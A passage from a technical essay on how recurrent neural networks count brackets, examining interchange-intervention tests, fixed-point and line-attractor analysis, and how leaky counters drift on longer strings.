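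They compared two programs. The Up-Down program is the one above with a trigger added. Count rises with each item and falls with each response, and the string ends when Count reaches zero in the response phase. The Up-Up program keeps two tallies, Demo Count for items and Resp Count for responses, and ends the string when they are equal. Both programs produce identical output on every string, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, but swaps can. Suppose the source has seen two items and given two responses, and the target has seen three items and given one response. Without a swap, the target would give two more responses.

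- Copying Count from the source sets it to 0, so the target should end immediately.
- Copying Demo Count sets it to 2. With one response already given, the target should give one more and then end.

Phase can also be copied on its own. In one of their examples, the target has seen one item and given one response, so it is about to end. Copying Phase from a run that is still in the item stage should take the target back to that stage with a Count of 0. If one more item and a trigger follow, the target should give one response and end.

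A swap counted as successful only if the network got every later response and the end symbol right. Grant and colleagues tried two kinds of alignment. An orthogonal alignment is a rotation as described above, which keeps the axes at right angles. A linear alignment can also stretch and slant the axes, as long as the transformation is reversible. These are the IIA scores:

| Network and task | Count, orthogonal | Demo Count, orthogonal | Count, linear | Demo Count, linear |
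|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| LSTM, Single-Object | 0.989 | 0.409 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 0.958 | 0.860 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| GRU, Multi-Object | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.991 | 0.917 |
| GRU, Single-Object | 0.908 | 0.606 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| GRU, Same-Object | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.991 | 0.974 |

With orthogonal alignments, the LSTMs fit the Up-Down program almost perfectly in the first two versions of the task, and fit the Up-Up program badly. Phase scored 0.991 in both. This is good evidence that these LSTMs keep one running count and reverse its direction at the trigger. The low scores matter as much as the high ones because gradient descent could search just as freely for a rotation that made the Up-Up program work.

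Grant and colleagues also ran the test on small transformers. These recompute the answer from the earlier symbols at each step instead of carrying a running total. Swaps of Count in them scored between 0.11 and 0.13. This is roughly the floor for the test, since a swap that does nothing still gives the right answer when the source and target have the same count.

The Same-Object GRUs solved the task, but neither program fit them under a rotation. The main directions of variation in one GRU's state showed a different solution. The state moved along a line during the items, then jumped at the trigger to the start of a parallel line. It moved along that line in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program, Increment-Up, to imitate this. With 4 items, its progress variable goes from 0 to 4, resets at the trigger, and then rises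 by 5 per response until it reaches 20. This variable scored only 58.1% with an orthogonal alignment, so Increment-Up was not a full description either.

In GRUs of different widths, IIA began to rise and levelled off during training at about the same times as accuracy. The networks did not seem to learn separate answers first and merge them into a count later. Wider GRUs tended to have higher IIA, possibly because extra dimensions make it easier for two variables to lie at right angles.

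### The two units that tracked the count

In a smaller LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues plotted every unit and found that two, units 12 and 18, followed the count closely. But when they copied the values of both units from one run to another, IIA was only 39.9%, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A one-dimensional linear alignment did much better on the same network, at 82.6% for Count and 84.7% for Phase. Along that dimension, the count moved in steps that looked like whole numbers. Grant and colleagues present the two-unit result as a warning against interpreting correlations without interventions.

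How far the warning applies to LSTMs depends on whether they copied values from h alone or from c as well. They describe the single-unit swaps in terms of entries in the "hidden state vector", and they locate units 12 and 18 in the 20-entry vector h. For DAS on LSTMs, however, they joined h and c into one longer vector. They never state that c stayed unchanged in the two-unit swap, but their wording suggests that they copied only values from h.

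If so, even a perfect counter would have done badly on this test. The swap would have left the count in c untouched, and the network would have recomputed h from it one symbol later. The comparison between 0.399 and 82.6% would also involve two changes at once, from units to a learned direction and from h alone to h and c together. (A score of 0.399 is still well above the transformers' 0.11 to 0.13, so the copied values probably had some effect. In an LSTM they could have reached c through the gates.)

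The result therefore supports only the conclusion that an entry of h can track the count without being enough to transfer it. It doesn't refute Weiss and colleagues' proposal, made after plotting c, that a single component of c holds the count. Testing that proposal would require copying one unit's c and h together without changing any other unit. The count would be in that unit if the swap worked, and spread across several units if the swap failed but one along a learned direction succeeded.

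### How many programs can one network fit?

The linear columns of the table raise a problem because, once the axes can slant, the LSTMs fit the Up-Up program nearly as well as the Up-Down program. Grant and colleagues suggest that this is because Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count, so a linear transformation can convert between them. Even the Same-Object GRU, whose states moved in a way that matched neither program, scored 0.991 for Count. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that an experimenter can recover Count and Phase variables from the GRU's state and use them to control it, not that the GRU has them as separate variables.

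Linear alignments do not always fit well, though. Increment-Up reached only 72.2% on a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% on a Same-Object GRU. A high linear score is therefore some evidence for a program, but weak evidence for that program over a close rival.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, took the problem to its limit. They proved that if the map from network to program can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem rests on a few further assumptions:

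- There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers.
- Different inputs always leave the network in different states, at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the program's variables.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that different inputs produce different states. Under that assumption, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the state and compute any variable from it. The map can then send each swapped value to a state that happens to produce the output the program requires. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

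An exact counter violates that assumption. The hand-built one-unit cell is in the same state after `(`, `(()` or `()(`, with c at 1 and h at 0.76. No map, however complicated, can recover from that state how many brackets the cell has read, so a program that needs this number cannot fit. The theorem therefore does not apply to an exact counter, but it may still apply to trained counters, which can be inexact. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that adds 0.99 for each opening bracket and subtracts 0.98 for each closing one. It would hold 0.99 after `(` and 1.00 after `(()`, and a sufficiently flexible map could use that difference of 0.01 to recover information that the network does not use.

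Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. One task asks whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. Using a reversible neural network as the map, they got more than 80% IIA on this task with small networks whose weights were random. On a sentence-completion task that requires choosing the right person's name, they got perfect alignment with untrained language models, and could also align the algorithm to small trained models that had failed to learn the task. Someone looking only at IIA would have concluded that the untrained models were running the algorithm.

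On the same task, by contrast, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps intuitively more trustworthy, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, but reply that a claim about implementation always depends on which maps one allows. They grant that a network implements a program under a very complicated map, since such a map would let someone control the network, but they deny that this makes the program a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs not used to build the map, and it probably won't if the map has little to do with how the network works. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this, since IIA was low when they fitted a map on sentences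 with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names.

This reply is persuasive for counting because the relevant test is easy to run. One could fit a rotation using counts up to 20, fix it, and then swap in a count of 40. If the direction carries the count, swaps should keep working for as long as the network itself counts correctly. A map that only stored what to do for each of the first 20 values would not work for 40. The quantities that Grant and colleagues held out (4, 9, 14 and 17) don't provide this test because they all lie between quantities the networks had seen.

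Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully prevent false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear alignments can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable an experimenter is looking for. With a more flexible map that combined a rotation with a further linear transformation, the search found a pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a false match doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the network may store it elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

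### Checks beyond the final output

IIA also has a limitation that no restriction on maps removes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that IIA compares the network with the program only at the output, so even a perfect score doesn't establish that the variables in between behave correctly. This is a serious problem for Dyck-1, where the output is the same at every depth above zero. If we set Count to 5 and then feed in one closing bracket, we can't tell from the output whether the count is now 4. We could tell by reading the same direction again after each symbol.

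Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, and deliberately broke some of those explanations. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when the experimenters also intervened on the parts that the explanation leaves out. For an LSTM with one supposed counter unit, this means scrambling the other units and checking that the count still works. If it doesn't, the explanation has left something out, such as another unit that corrects the first one's errors. Their new score, Causal Abstraction Error, includes this check and can stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

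Another control is to copy the count from a run with the same count as the target, which should change nothing. This control failed in *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), which studied text-to-speech models that lose count of repeated words. In the largest model tested, copying from a source with the same count shifted the result by a median of 0.246, compared with 0.217 for a source with a different count. The swap evidently measured the disruption caused by inserting material from another run, and the researchers drew no causal conclusion about the count. For brackets, one could copy from a run that has read `(()` into one that has read `(`. The hand-built cell passes this test exactly, because the two states are identical.

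### States the network never visits

Swaps can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If all the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found the same kind of displacement in three widely used intervention methods, including a version of DAS applied to a large language model.

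The bracket cell's natural states are even more constrained. They lie on a curve, because h always equals tanh(c). Overwriting c with 3 while h is 0 moves the state off that curve. This is harmless after one step in the one-unit cell, but it can set off the alarm in the two-unit recogniser.

Grant, Han and colleagues call the alarm's kind of response a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states but affects behaviour after an intervention. Such pathways can also make a wrong hypothesis look right. In a small network they built by hand, shifting states from category B by the average difference between A and B changed the answer to A. But for one of the two B states, the change came entirely from a unit that no natural example of A or B activates. The intervention therefore reveals little about how the network normally recognises A.

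They also warn about changes that stay dormant until the right context occurs, and the recogniser provides an example of this too. After the faulty swap, if the next symbol is an opening bracket, the alarm stays off, the cell recomputes h from c, and everything afterwards is correct, but if the next symbol is a closing bracket, the alarm switches on and stays on. A tester who always continued with an opening bracket would therefore record a perfect score.

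Their partial remedy is to fit the alignment with an added penalty on the distance between each swapped state and the average natural state with the intended variable values. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty used on its own cut the measured displacement from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes not used in fitting. Grant, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful displacements from harmless ones. For the exact bracket cell, copying c and h together is enough to keep the state on its curve.

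### What a high score covers

The Multi-Object GRUs scored 0.946 for Count under a rotation, even though a saturated GRU cannot count without limit. These facts are compatible because the experiment involved only counts from 0 to 20, and a GRU state confined between −1 and 1 can hold 21 distinguishable values, especially with 128 units. A program whose Count stops at 20 would give the same result for every swap in the experiment as one whose Count can grow forever. As Geiger and colleagues note, interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. A high IIA can therefore show that a network uses a count within the tested range, but it is not evidence of an unbounded counter in a GRU or an LSTM.

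Even inside that range, the count in the GRUs did not behave exactly like the program's whole number. Grant and colleagues found that swaps in a 128-unit GRU failed more often when the counts were large and when the source and target counts were far apart. Success declined fairly smoothly in both cases. They compare this to a well-known pattern in people, who are slower and less accurate at comparing numbers that are large or close together, though distance has the opposite effect in the GRU.

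Uneven practice may be part of the explanation, though Grant and colleagues didn't test this. A network that counts to 20 passes through every smaller number on the way, so it gets more practice with small counts. The swaps used to train the alignment also contained more small values. But in the Up-Down program, replacing 2 with 18 is no harder than replacing 2 with 3. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable "graded", because its errors depend on size and distance, as one would expect of a position on a continuous scale.

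## How does the same cell look as an integrator?

The two quantities in the integrator account, the push from each symbol and the leak, are both in the LSTM's update rule. For a single unit whose gates depend only on the current symbol, the rule becomes

```
on "("     c' = f·c + u
on ")"     c' = f·c - d
```

Here c is the cell state before the symbol, c' is the cell state after it, and f is the forget gate. The product of the input gate and the candidate has size u on an upward step and d on a downward step. The leak is 1 − f. In the hand-built Dyck-1 cell, f, u and d are all exactly 1. A trained cell's forget gate may differ between the two brackets, but one value is enough to show how such a cell behaves.

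### Fixed points, eigenvalues and time constants

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Under a run of opening brackets, it is the value of c that satisfies c = f·c + u, which is u/(1 − f). Each opening bracket multiplies the cell's distance from that point by f, so f is the update's eigenvalue, the factor by which it multiplies a small displacement. Displacements shrink if the eigenvalue is between 0 and 1, keep their size if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1.

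Eigenvalues such as 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly equal but correspond to memories of very different lengths. Researchers therefore convert each eigenvalue f to a time constant, −1/ln f, the number of steps a displacement takes to fall to about 37% of its original size.

Suppose no bracket arrives and the update is just c' = f·c. If f is 1, every value of c is a fixed point. These fixed points form a line, and the cell stays at the value it had after the last bracket. If f is slightly below 1, the only fixed point is zero, and every stored total decays towards it. With f = 0.9999, the time constant is about 10,000 steps, and a total takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

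During a run of opening brackets, the exact counter has no fixed point, since c' is always c + 1. With f = 0.9999 and u = 1, the leaky cell has one at 1/0.0001 = 10,000.

| Opening brackets read | Exact counter | Cell with f = 0.9999 | Leaky cell's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.996 | 0.999 |
| 25 | 25 | 24.97 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.51 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 951.7 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.368 |

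A balanced string of 50 symbols can't go deeper than 25, and at that depth the leaky cell is off by 0.03. A plot of its cell state over such strings would look like a perfect counter. In the integrator account, though, each bracket moves the cell a ten-thousandth of the way to one of two distant points, 10,000 for an opening bracket and (if d is also 1) −10,000 for a closing one.

An LSTM can have a long time constant without huge weights. If s is the weighted sum that feeds the forget gate, the time constant is close to e^s once s is larger than about 3. A sum of 4 gives 55 steps, 6 gives 404, 8 gives about 2,980 and 10 gives about 22,000. The time constant is always finite in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it becomes infinite when the sum exceeds about 17, because the gate rounds to exactly 1.

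In these terms, the earlier GRU counter with its gate at 0.9 has a fixed point at 1 and a time constant of 9.5 steps. Raising the gate to 0.9999 would lengthen the time constant to 10,000 steps, but it would also cut the step to 0.0001 and leave the fixed point at 1.

### Near zero, the step depends on the depth

Where the gates read h, as they usually do in trained networks, u and d vary with depth. To see the effect by itself, take a cell that doesn't leak (f = 1), has an open output gate, and has a candidate of exactly +1 or −1. Let its input gate be σ(2 + h). The size of each step is then the value of the input gate, and a run of opening brackets gives

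```
depth                0      1      2      3      4      5
cell state c       0.000  0.881  1.818  2.768  3.721  4.673
hidden state h     0.000  0.707  0.949  0.992  0.999  1.000
size of next step  0.881  0.937  0.950  0.952  0.953  0.953
```

The first step is about 8% smaller than the later ones. From depth 4 on, every step is 0.953. The cell behaves like a constant-step integrator except in the region where the network has to test for zero.

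The uneven steps don't fully cancel as the brackets close. A closing bracket at depth 5 uses the gate value for depth 5, while the opening bracket that led there used the value for depth 4. After five opening and five closing brackets, the cell ends at −0.07 instead of 0. It also ends at −0.07 after fifty of each, because the saturated steps cancel and the shortfall comes almost entirely from the first step up. An output threshold between 0 and 1 tolerates one such error, but the error can grow with repeated returns to depth 0.

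In this example, the forget gate and the eigenvalue also differ when c is near zero. The forget gate is exactly 1, but the eigenvalue is about 1.10 for an opening bracket and 0.90 for a closing one, because a slightly higher c gives a slightly higher h, which opens the input gate further. A researcher who looked only at the forget gates would miss this part of the dynamics. At depth 5, both eigenvalues are 1.00 to two decimal places.

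### How fixed-point analysis works

For a network with hundreds of units, nobody can solve these equations by hand. The usual tool is a numerical method from Sussillo and Barak (2012). Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied it to their sentiment networks as follows:

1. Hold the input constant (they set it to zero) and choose a starting state from among those the network visits on real data.
2. Adjust the state by gradient descent until one update barely changes it. The quantity to minimise is q, the squared difference between the state before and after the update, averaged over units. Repeat from many starting states.
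3. At each slow point found this way, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each component of the new state changes when each component of the old state changes slightly. Near that point, the table defines a linear system that approximates the network.
4. Compute the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Each one belongs to a direction in the state space and gives the rate at which displacements in that direction shrink or grow.

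A line attractor appears in this analysis as a chain of slow points. Each slow point has one eigenvalue close to 1, for movement along the chain, and other eigenvalues well below 1, for displacements off it.

The hand-built bracket cell is small enough to check on paper. Its full state is the pair (c, h). If we set the candidate to 0 so that the cell only holds its value, every pair with h = tanh(c) is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to movement along this curve, and the 0 to a mismatch between h and c, which disappears after one update. This is why a stale h lasted only one symbol after an interchange intervention in that cell. When holding its value, the cell is therefore fully a line attractor, since it keeps its position along the curve and loses any displacement off it.

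The theoretical justification for step 3 has a gap in this case. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) bases the method on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point. For an update rule, hyperbolic means that no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. An exact line attractor has such an eigenvalue at every point, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem can apply to an approximate line attractor, but only in a neighbourhood of each fixed point, and that neighbourhood may be small. Justifying the method for integrators therefore depends largely on checking its predictions against the full network.

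### Integration in sentiment networks

The sentiment study made these checks, and it remains the closest to a full demonstration that an LSTM integrates along a line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four recurrent designs on three sets of reviews, and used the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as their main example. When they started it from a typical state and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They found about 500 slow points, which lay along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the output layer's weights, so position along the curve corresponded to a degree of favourability.

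At each slow point, one eigenvalue was close to 1, which gives the decay time of around 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of around 100 words, and the rest had shorter ones. In the linear approximation, each word adds a fixed push along the slow direction, and each later word multiplies what remains of that push by the eigenvalue. The leaky bracket cell works the same way, with brackets in place of words. About 84% of the first word's effect along the slow direction remains at the end of an average-length review.

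The linear approximation was good for single steps but poor over whole reviews. Predicting each next state from the nearest slow point gave an error of around 10%. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the approximation for many steps, these errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. But a linear model they trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. They concluded that the accumulated errors caused the loss of accuracy, and that the task needs little more than a sum.

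The study describes the networks as "simply counting the number of positive and negative words". A classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, close to the LSTM's 95.1%, which supports this description. But this counting doesn't have to be as exact as bracket counting. Losing 16% of an early word's contribution rarely changes a review's classification from positive to negative, whereas a network that lost 16% of a depth of 25 would miscount the depth by four. The study is strong evidence that LSTMs learn to integrate, but not that they do it accurately enough to match brackets.

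A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), came closer to exact arithmetic. It uses an invented language whose ordinary words are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A modifier like "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and one like "not" reverses the sign of the next four. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained recurrent networks to output the running total. A GRU that learned the task kept the total as a position along a line attractor.

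In that GRU, the two modifier words pushed the state sideways, off the line. While it was there, the same word moved it along the line by a different amount than usual or in the opposite direction. The effect of "not" and the sideways displacement both lasted four steps. A network for a^n b a^n needs a similar switch at the b. The counter account uses a separate variable such as Phase for this, while in the integrator account the state can switch by moving in a second direction.

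### Brackets have no neutral symbol

No published study appears to have run the full fixed-point analysis on an LSTM trained on a^n b^n, Dyck-1 or another counting language. The closest work is by Dave and colleagues, who analysed the squashing functions inside the LSTM. They proved that if w is large enough and b lies in a suitable range, tanh(wx + b) equals x at three values of x, and the outer two are stable. They then assumed that a long run of a's brings the candidate close to the upper value and a run of b's brings it close to the lower one. Under that assumption, the cell state after a^n b^n is n times the sum of the two values, which is zero only if they are exact opposites.

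This analysis explains how a step imbalance could arise, but it covers tanh fed its own output. An LSTM's candidate is computed from the hidden state instead of its own previous value, and the analysis leaves out the forget gate. It therefore doesn't give eigenvalues or time constants for a trained counter.

Anyone who tries the full analysis on brackets will run into a difficulty with the first step. For the sentiment networks, zero was a sensible choice of constant input, since the average word vector was very close to zero and neutral words barely moved the state. Dyck-1 has no neutral symbol. Every input is a push up or a push down, and a network trained on it never receives an input of zero. Consider two versions of the hand-built cell that differ only in how they compute the candidate:

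```
cell A     tanh(127·[symbol is "("] - 127·[symbol is ")"])
cell B     tanh(254·[symbol is "("] - 127)
```

Both candidates are +1 on an opening bracket and −1 on a closing one, so the two cells behave identically on every string. With no symbol, the candidate is 0 in cell A and −1 in cell B. An analysis at zero input would therefore find a line of fixed points in A but none in B, where the state would fall by 1 at every step. This difference is unrelated to how either cell processes brackets.

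It is safer to analyse the network separately for each symbol. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does something similar for the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier whose memory changes at every step. Each new memory gives the network a different fixed point, and a typical step leaves only 11% of the distance to it, so the state follows the moving fixed point closely, one step behind. A leaky bracket cell also has a different fixed point for each input, but with f = 0.9999 a step leaves 99.99% of the distance, so the cell never gets near either fixed point.

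Analyzing the two brackets separately can also reveal different effects on memory that an analysis at a single made-up input could miss. In the LSTMs that Dave and colleagues trained on Dyck-1, the cell state moved steadily in one direction during a run of opening brackets, then collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. If a low forget gate caused the collapse, the eigenvalue would be near 1 for an opening bracket and well below 1 for a closing one.

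Another option is to treat the pair `()` as a neutral word, since it leaves the depth unchanged. Applying the two updates in turn gives

```
c' = f·(f·c + u) - d = f²·c + f·u - d
```

If f is 1 and the steps for `(` and `)` are equal in size, the update over the pair `()` reduces to c' = c, so the states again form a line of fixed points. With f = 0.9999 and steps of 1, the update has a single fixed point at −0.5 and an eigenvalue of 0.9998, so repeated pairs move the count very slowly towards −0.5. The network actually reads `()`, whereas it does not read an input of zero.

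### Counting by shrinking and growing

Some networks count without being integrators. A simple recurrent network has no separate cell state and squashes its whole state at every step, so its state can't move along an unlimited line. In the 1990s, researchers found that such networks can count by moving their state towards one fixed point and then away from another.

In the simplest version, the state is a single number that starts at 1. Each a halves it and each b doubles it:

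```
symbol             a     a     a     b     b     b
state       1     1/2   1/4   1/8   1/4   1/2    1
```

The string is complete when the state returns to 1, which an output threshold at 0.75 can detect. Zero is a fixed point of both operations, stable under halving (eigenvalue 1/2) and unstable under doubling (eigenvalue 2). The method also works for brackets in principle. On `(()())`, the state goes through 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1.

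Wiles and Elman (1995) found a version of this in *Learning to count without a counter*. They trained 20 networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a^n b^n strings with n up to 11. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one that rose with each a. During the a's, one unit jumped from side to side of a fixed point, landing slightly closer each time. The first b shut that unit down and activated the other, which jumped farther and farther from its own fixed point until it crossed the output threshold. (In the simple version, the multipliers would be −1/2 and −2.) Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

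Their best network was correct up to n = 18, and slightly adjusting its recurrent weights by hand extended this to 85. But with further training, the successful networks lost their ability to generalise.

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues later examined about 200 networks that had learned a^n b^n under various training settings, and all of them used oscillations. The first unit's eigenvalue must lie between −1 and 0 so that its jumps shrink, and the second unit's must be below −1 so that its jumps grow. To count high, the network needs both eigenvalues to be close to −1. With an eigenvalue of −0.5, the distances from the fixed point after 20 and 21 a's differ by less than a millionth, compared with about 0.012 for an eigenvalue of −0.9. At exactly −1, the jumps would stay the same size and the network could not count. The useful weights therefore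 lie near a bifurcation, a boundary where a small change in the weights produces a different kind of behaviour.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) developed this analysis further in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. Tiňo, Horne and Giles (2001) credit them with showing that saddle points often produce stack-like behaviour in such networks. A saddle point attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others, so one point can support both the shrinking and the growing. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) then reported networks that could also copy a count and store it for later.

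The counter account does not distinguish the halving network from an integrator. If Count is the number of unmatched a's, the network stores it as 2 to the power −Count, and copying the state from one run to another would transfer the count. But to raise the count by 2, an experimenter would have to divide the network's state by 4, whereas in the hand-built LSTM cell they would add 2.

The two mechanisms also respond differently to errors. Suppose noise adds 0.001 to the state after ten a's. In an exact integrator the error is still 0.001 after ten b's, which is too small to matter. In the halving network the state after ten a's is only 0.00098, so the noise roughly doubles it, and the network predicts the end of the string one b too early. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that such networks need arbitrarily high precision to handle strings of any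 length, and they expected noise to make mistakes gradually more likely as strings get longer. The difference between the two mechanisms fits Merrill's experiment, in which noise in the state ruined the counting of a simple recurrent network but left the LSTM's almost unaffected.

### Why an exact line is fragile

An exact integrator avoids amplifying errors, but it exists only at precise parameter values. Suppose that on a neutral input the update is c' = f·c + b, where b is a small unwanted push. The fixed points are then:

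| f | b | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | every value of c |
| 0.9999 | 0 | only c = 0 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | none, and c rises forever |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | only c = 1 |

A change of one ten-thousandth in either parameter replaces an infinite line of fixed points with a single point or none. With more units, the line can fail in more ways, because the push must be zero and the eigenvalue must be 1 at every point along it. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) say in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* that small changes in a system's parameters almost always destroy a continuous attractor, which is a line, ring or surface of fixed points.

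Rounding partly protects a saturated LSTM from this fragility. In the hand-built cell, changing the forget gate's sum from 127 to 126 has no effect, because the gate rounds to exactly 1 either way. Rounding protects the candidate's limits of +1 and −1 in the same way. The fragility matters for cells whose sums are too small for this rounding to occur. For example, a forget gate of 0.9999 has a sum of only about 9.2.

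Training doesn't always produce even an approximate line attractor. Beer and Barak (2018), in *One step back, two steps forward*, trained simple recurrent networks to hold a value between 1 and 5 after the stimulus had ended, adjusting only the output weights. With a learning rule called FORCE, which protects states that earlier examples relied on, the networks developed an approximate line attractor. With ordinary step-by-step error correction, each new example destroyed the fixed point the previous one had created. After 300 examples, such a network had one fixed point, near 4.2, and a further 10,000 examples did not produce a line attractor.

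The main reply to the fine-tuning problem is that a network doesn't need an exact line of fixed points. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) begins with a two-unit system that has such a line. Small changes to its parameters leave either one stable fixed point or two stable ones with a saddle point between them. Either way, a path close to the old line survives, and states off the path still return to it quickly and then drift slowly along it. A known theorem guarantees this for any sufficiently small change, provided the original line or ring is bounded and attracts nearby states strongly enough.

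They also derive a limit on how much the system forgets. Averaged over starting positions, the stored value moves in time t by at most t times the fastest drift speed anywhere on the path. In a bracket cell with f = 0.9999 that holds a value of at most 25, the fastest drift is 0.0025 per step, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.25. The cell would lose 0.249 over those steps from a value of 25, and less from smaller values.

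The theory behind this result is for systems that change continuously in time, and it assumes that the set of stored values is bounded. A counter's line of stored values has no end, and in a leaky cell the drift speed is (1 − f)·c, which grows with depth, so no single maximum speed holds for all depths. The bound is useful if we choose a maximum depth first, but it can't show that a cell counts without limit.

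Ságodi and colleagues tested the theory on simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. Some had to track a heading by summing turning speeds, and others had to remember an angle. Unlike a bracket count, an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a ring can hold every possible value. All the solutions they found had a slow ring-shaped path, usually with a limited number of stable points on it. Over the 256 steps used in training, the networks' memory errors stayed within the predicted bound. Over much longer periods, the stored angle typically drifted to one of the stable points. The error then depended on the number and spacing of these points, so two networks that were equally accurate at 256 steps could differ greatly later.

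## What does each account predict for longer strings?

Two bracket counters can behave identically on short strings but differently on longer ones, much as the angle-storing networks diverged after their trained duration. How the counters diverge depends on the kind of error in each cell, and we can predict the pattern with a few lines of algebra.

### The exact counter

An exact counter fails only when the count becomes too large for the number format, however long the string is. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the limit is 2^24, or 16,777,216. At that limit, more opening brackets leave the cell unchanged, but each closing bracket still subtracts 1. If a string opens five more brackets after reaching the limit, the cell reaches zero five closing brackets too early.

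This limit applies to nesting depth, not string length. A balanced string must have at least 33,554,434 symbols to exceed it, and a string that only repeats `()` never exceeds it at any length.

A count held in a squashed state has a lower maximum. Dave and colleagues estimate it for a simple recurrent network by taking the part of tanh's range between −0.9 and 0.9 and dividing its width by ten times the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic can represent near 1. This gives about 1.5 million levels, which they reduce by an unspecified factor because the state also has to store other information. To use all 1.5 million levels, the network would have to change its state by about a millionth per symbol.

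### The leftover in an imperfect cell

In the leaky cell, an opening bracket changes c by u minus the leak times c, and a closing bracket changes it by −d minus the leak times c. Adding up these changes over a balanced string with N pairs of brackets gives the value left in the cell at the end, which should be zero:

```
leftover = N·(u - d) - leak · (sum of c before each step)
```

This is exact, but it requires knowing c at every step. If the steps are close to 1 and the errors are still small, c is close to the depth, so to first order

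```
leftover ≈ N·(u - d) - leak · (sum of depth over all steps)
```

The string `(()())` has three bracket pairs, so N is 3, and its depths 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 add up to 7. With an upward step of 1, a downward step of 1.001 and a leak of 0.0001, the leftover is about 3 × (1 − 1.001) − 0.0001 × 7 = −0.003 − 0.0007 = −0.0037. Dave and colleagues' expression for a^n b^n, n times the sum of the two candidate values, corresponds to the first term and omits the leak term.

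For a^n b^n the depths add up to n², so the leak's contribution grows with the square of n. If u and d are both 1, there is also an exact formula. The n a's bring the cell to (1 − f^n)/(1 − f). The n b's multiply that value by f^n and subtract the same amount again, which leaves

```
leftover = -(1 - f^n)² / (1 - f)
```

The table compares a cell that only leaks with a cell that has no leak but loses 0.0025 on every pair.

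| n | Leak of 0.0001, first order | Leak of 0.0001, exact | Imbalance of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.0625 | −0.0624 | −0.0625 |
| 50 | −0.250 | −0.249 | −0.125 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.990 | −0.250 |
| 500 | −25.0 | −23.8 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | −100 | −90.6 | −2.50 |

At n = 25, the greatest depth in a 50-symbol string, the two cells differ by about 0.0001. At n = 500, one is off by nearly 24 and the other by little more than 1. The first-order formula overstates the leak at large n because a count that has already shrunk loses less at each step.

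Deep strings are an extreme case. A string picked at random from all the balanced strings of 1,000 symbols typically has an average depth of about 19, and a leak of 0.0001 leaves the cell at roughly −2, compared with −23.8 for the deep string.

### Which strings reveal which error

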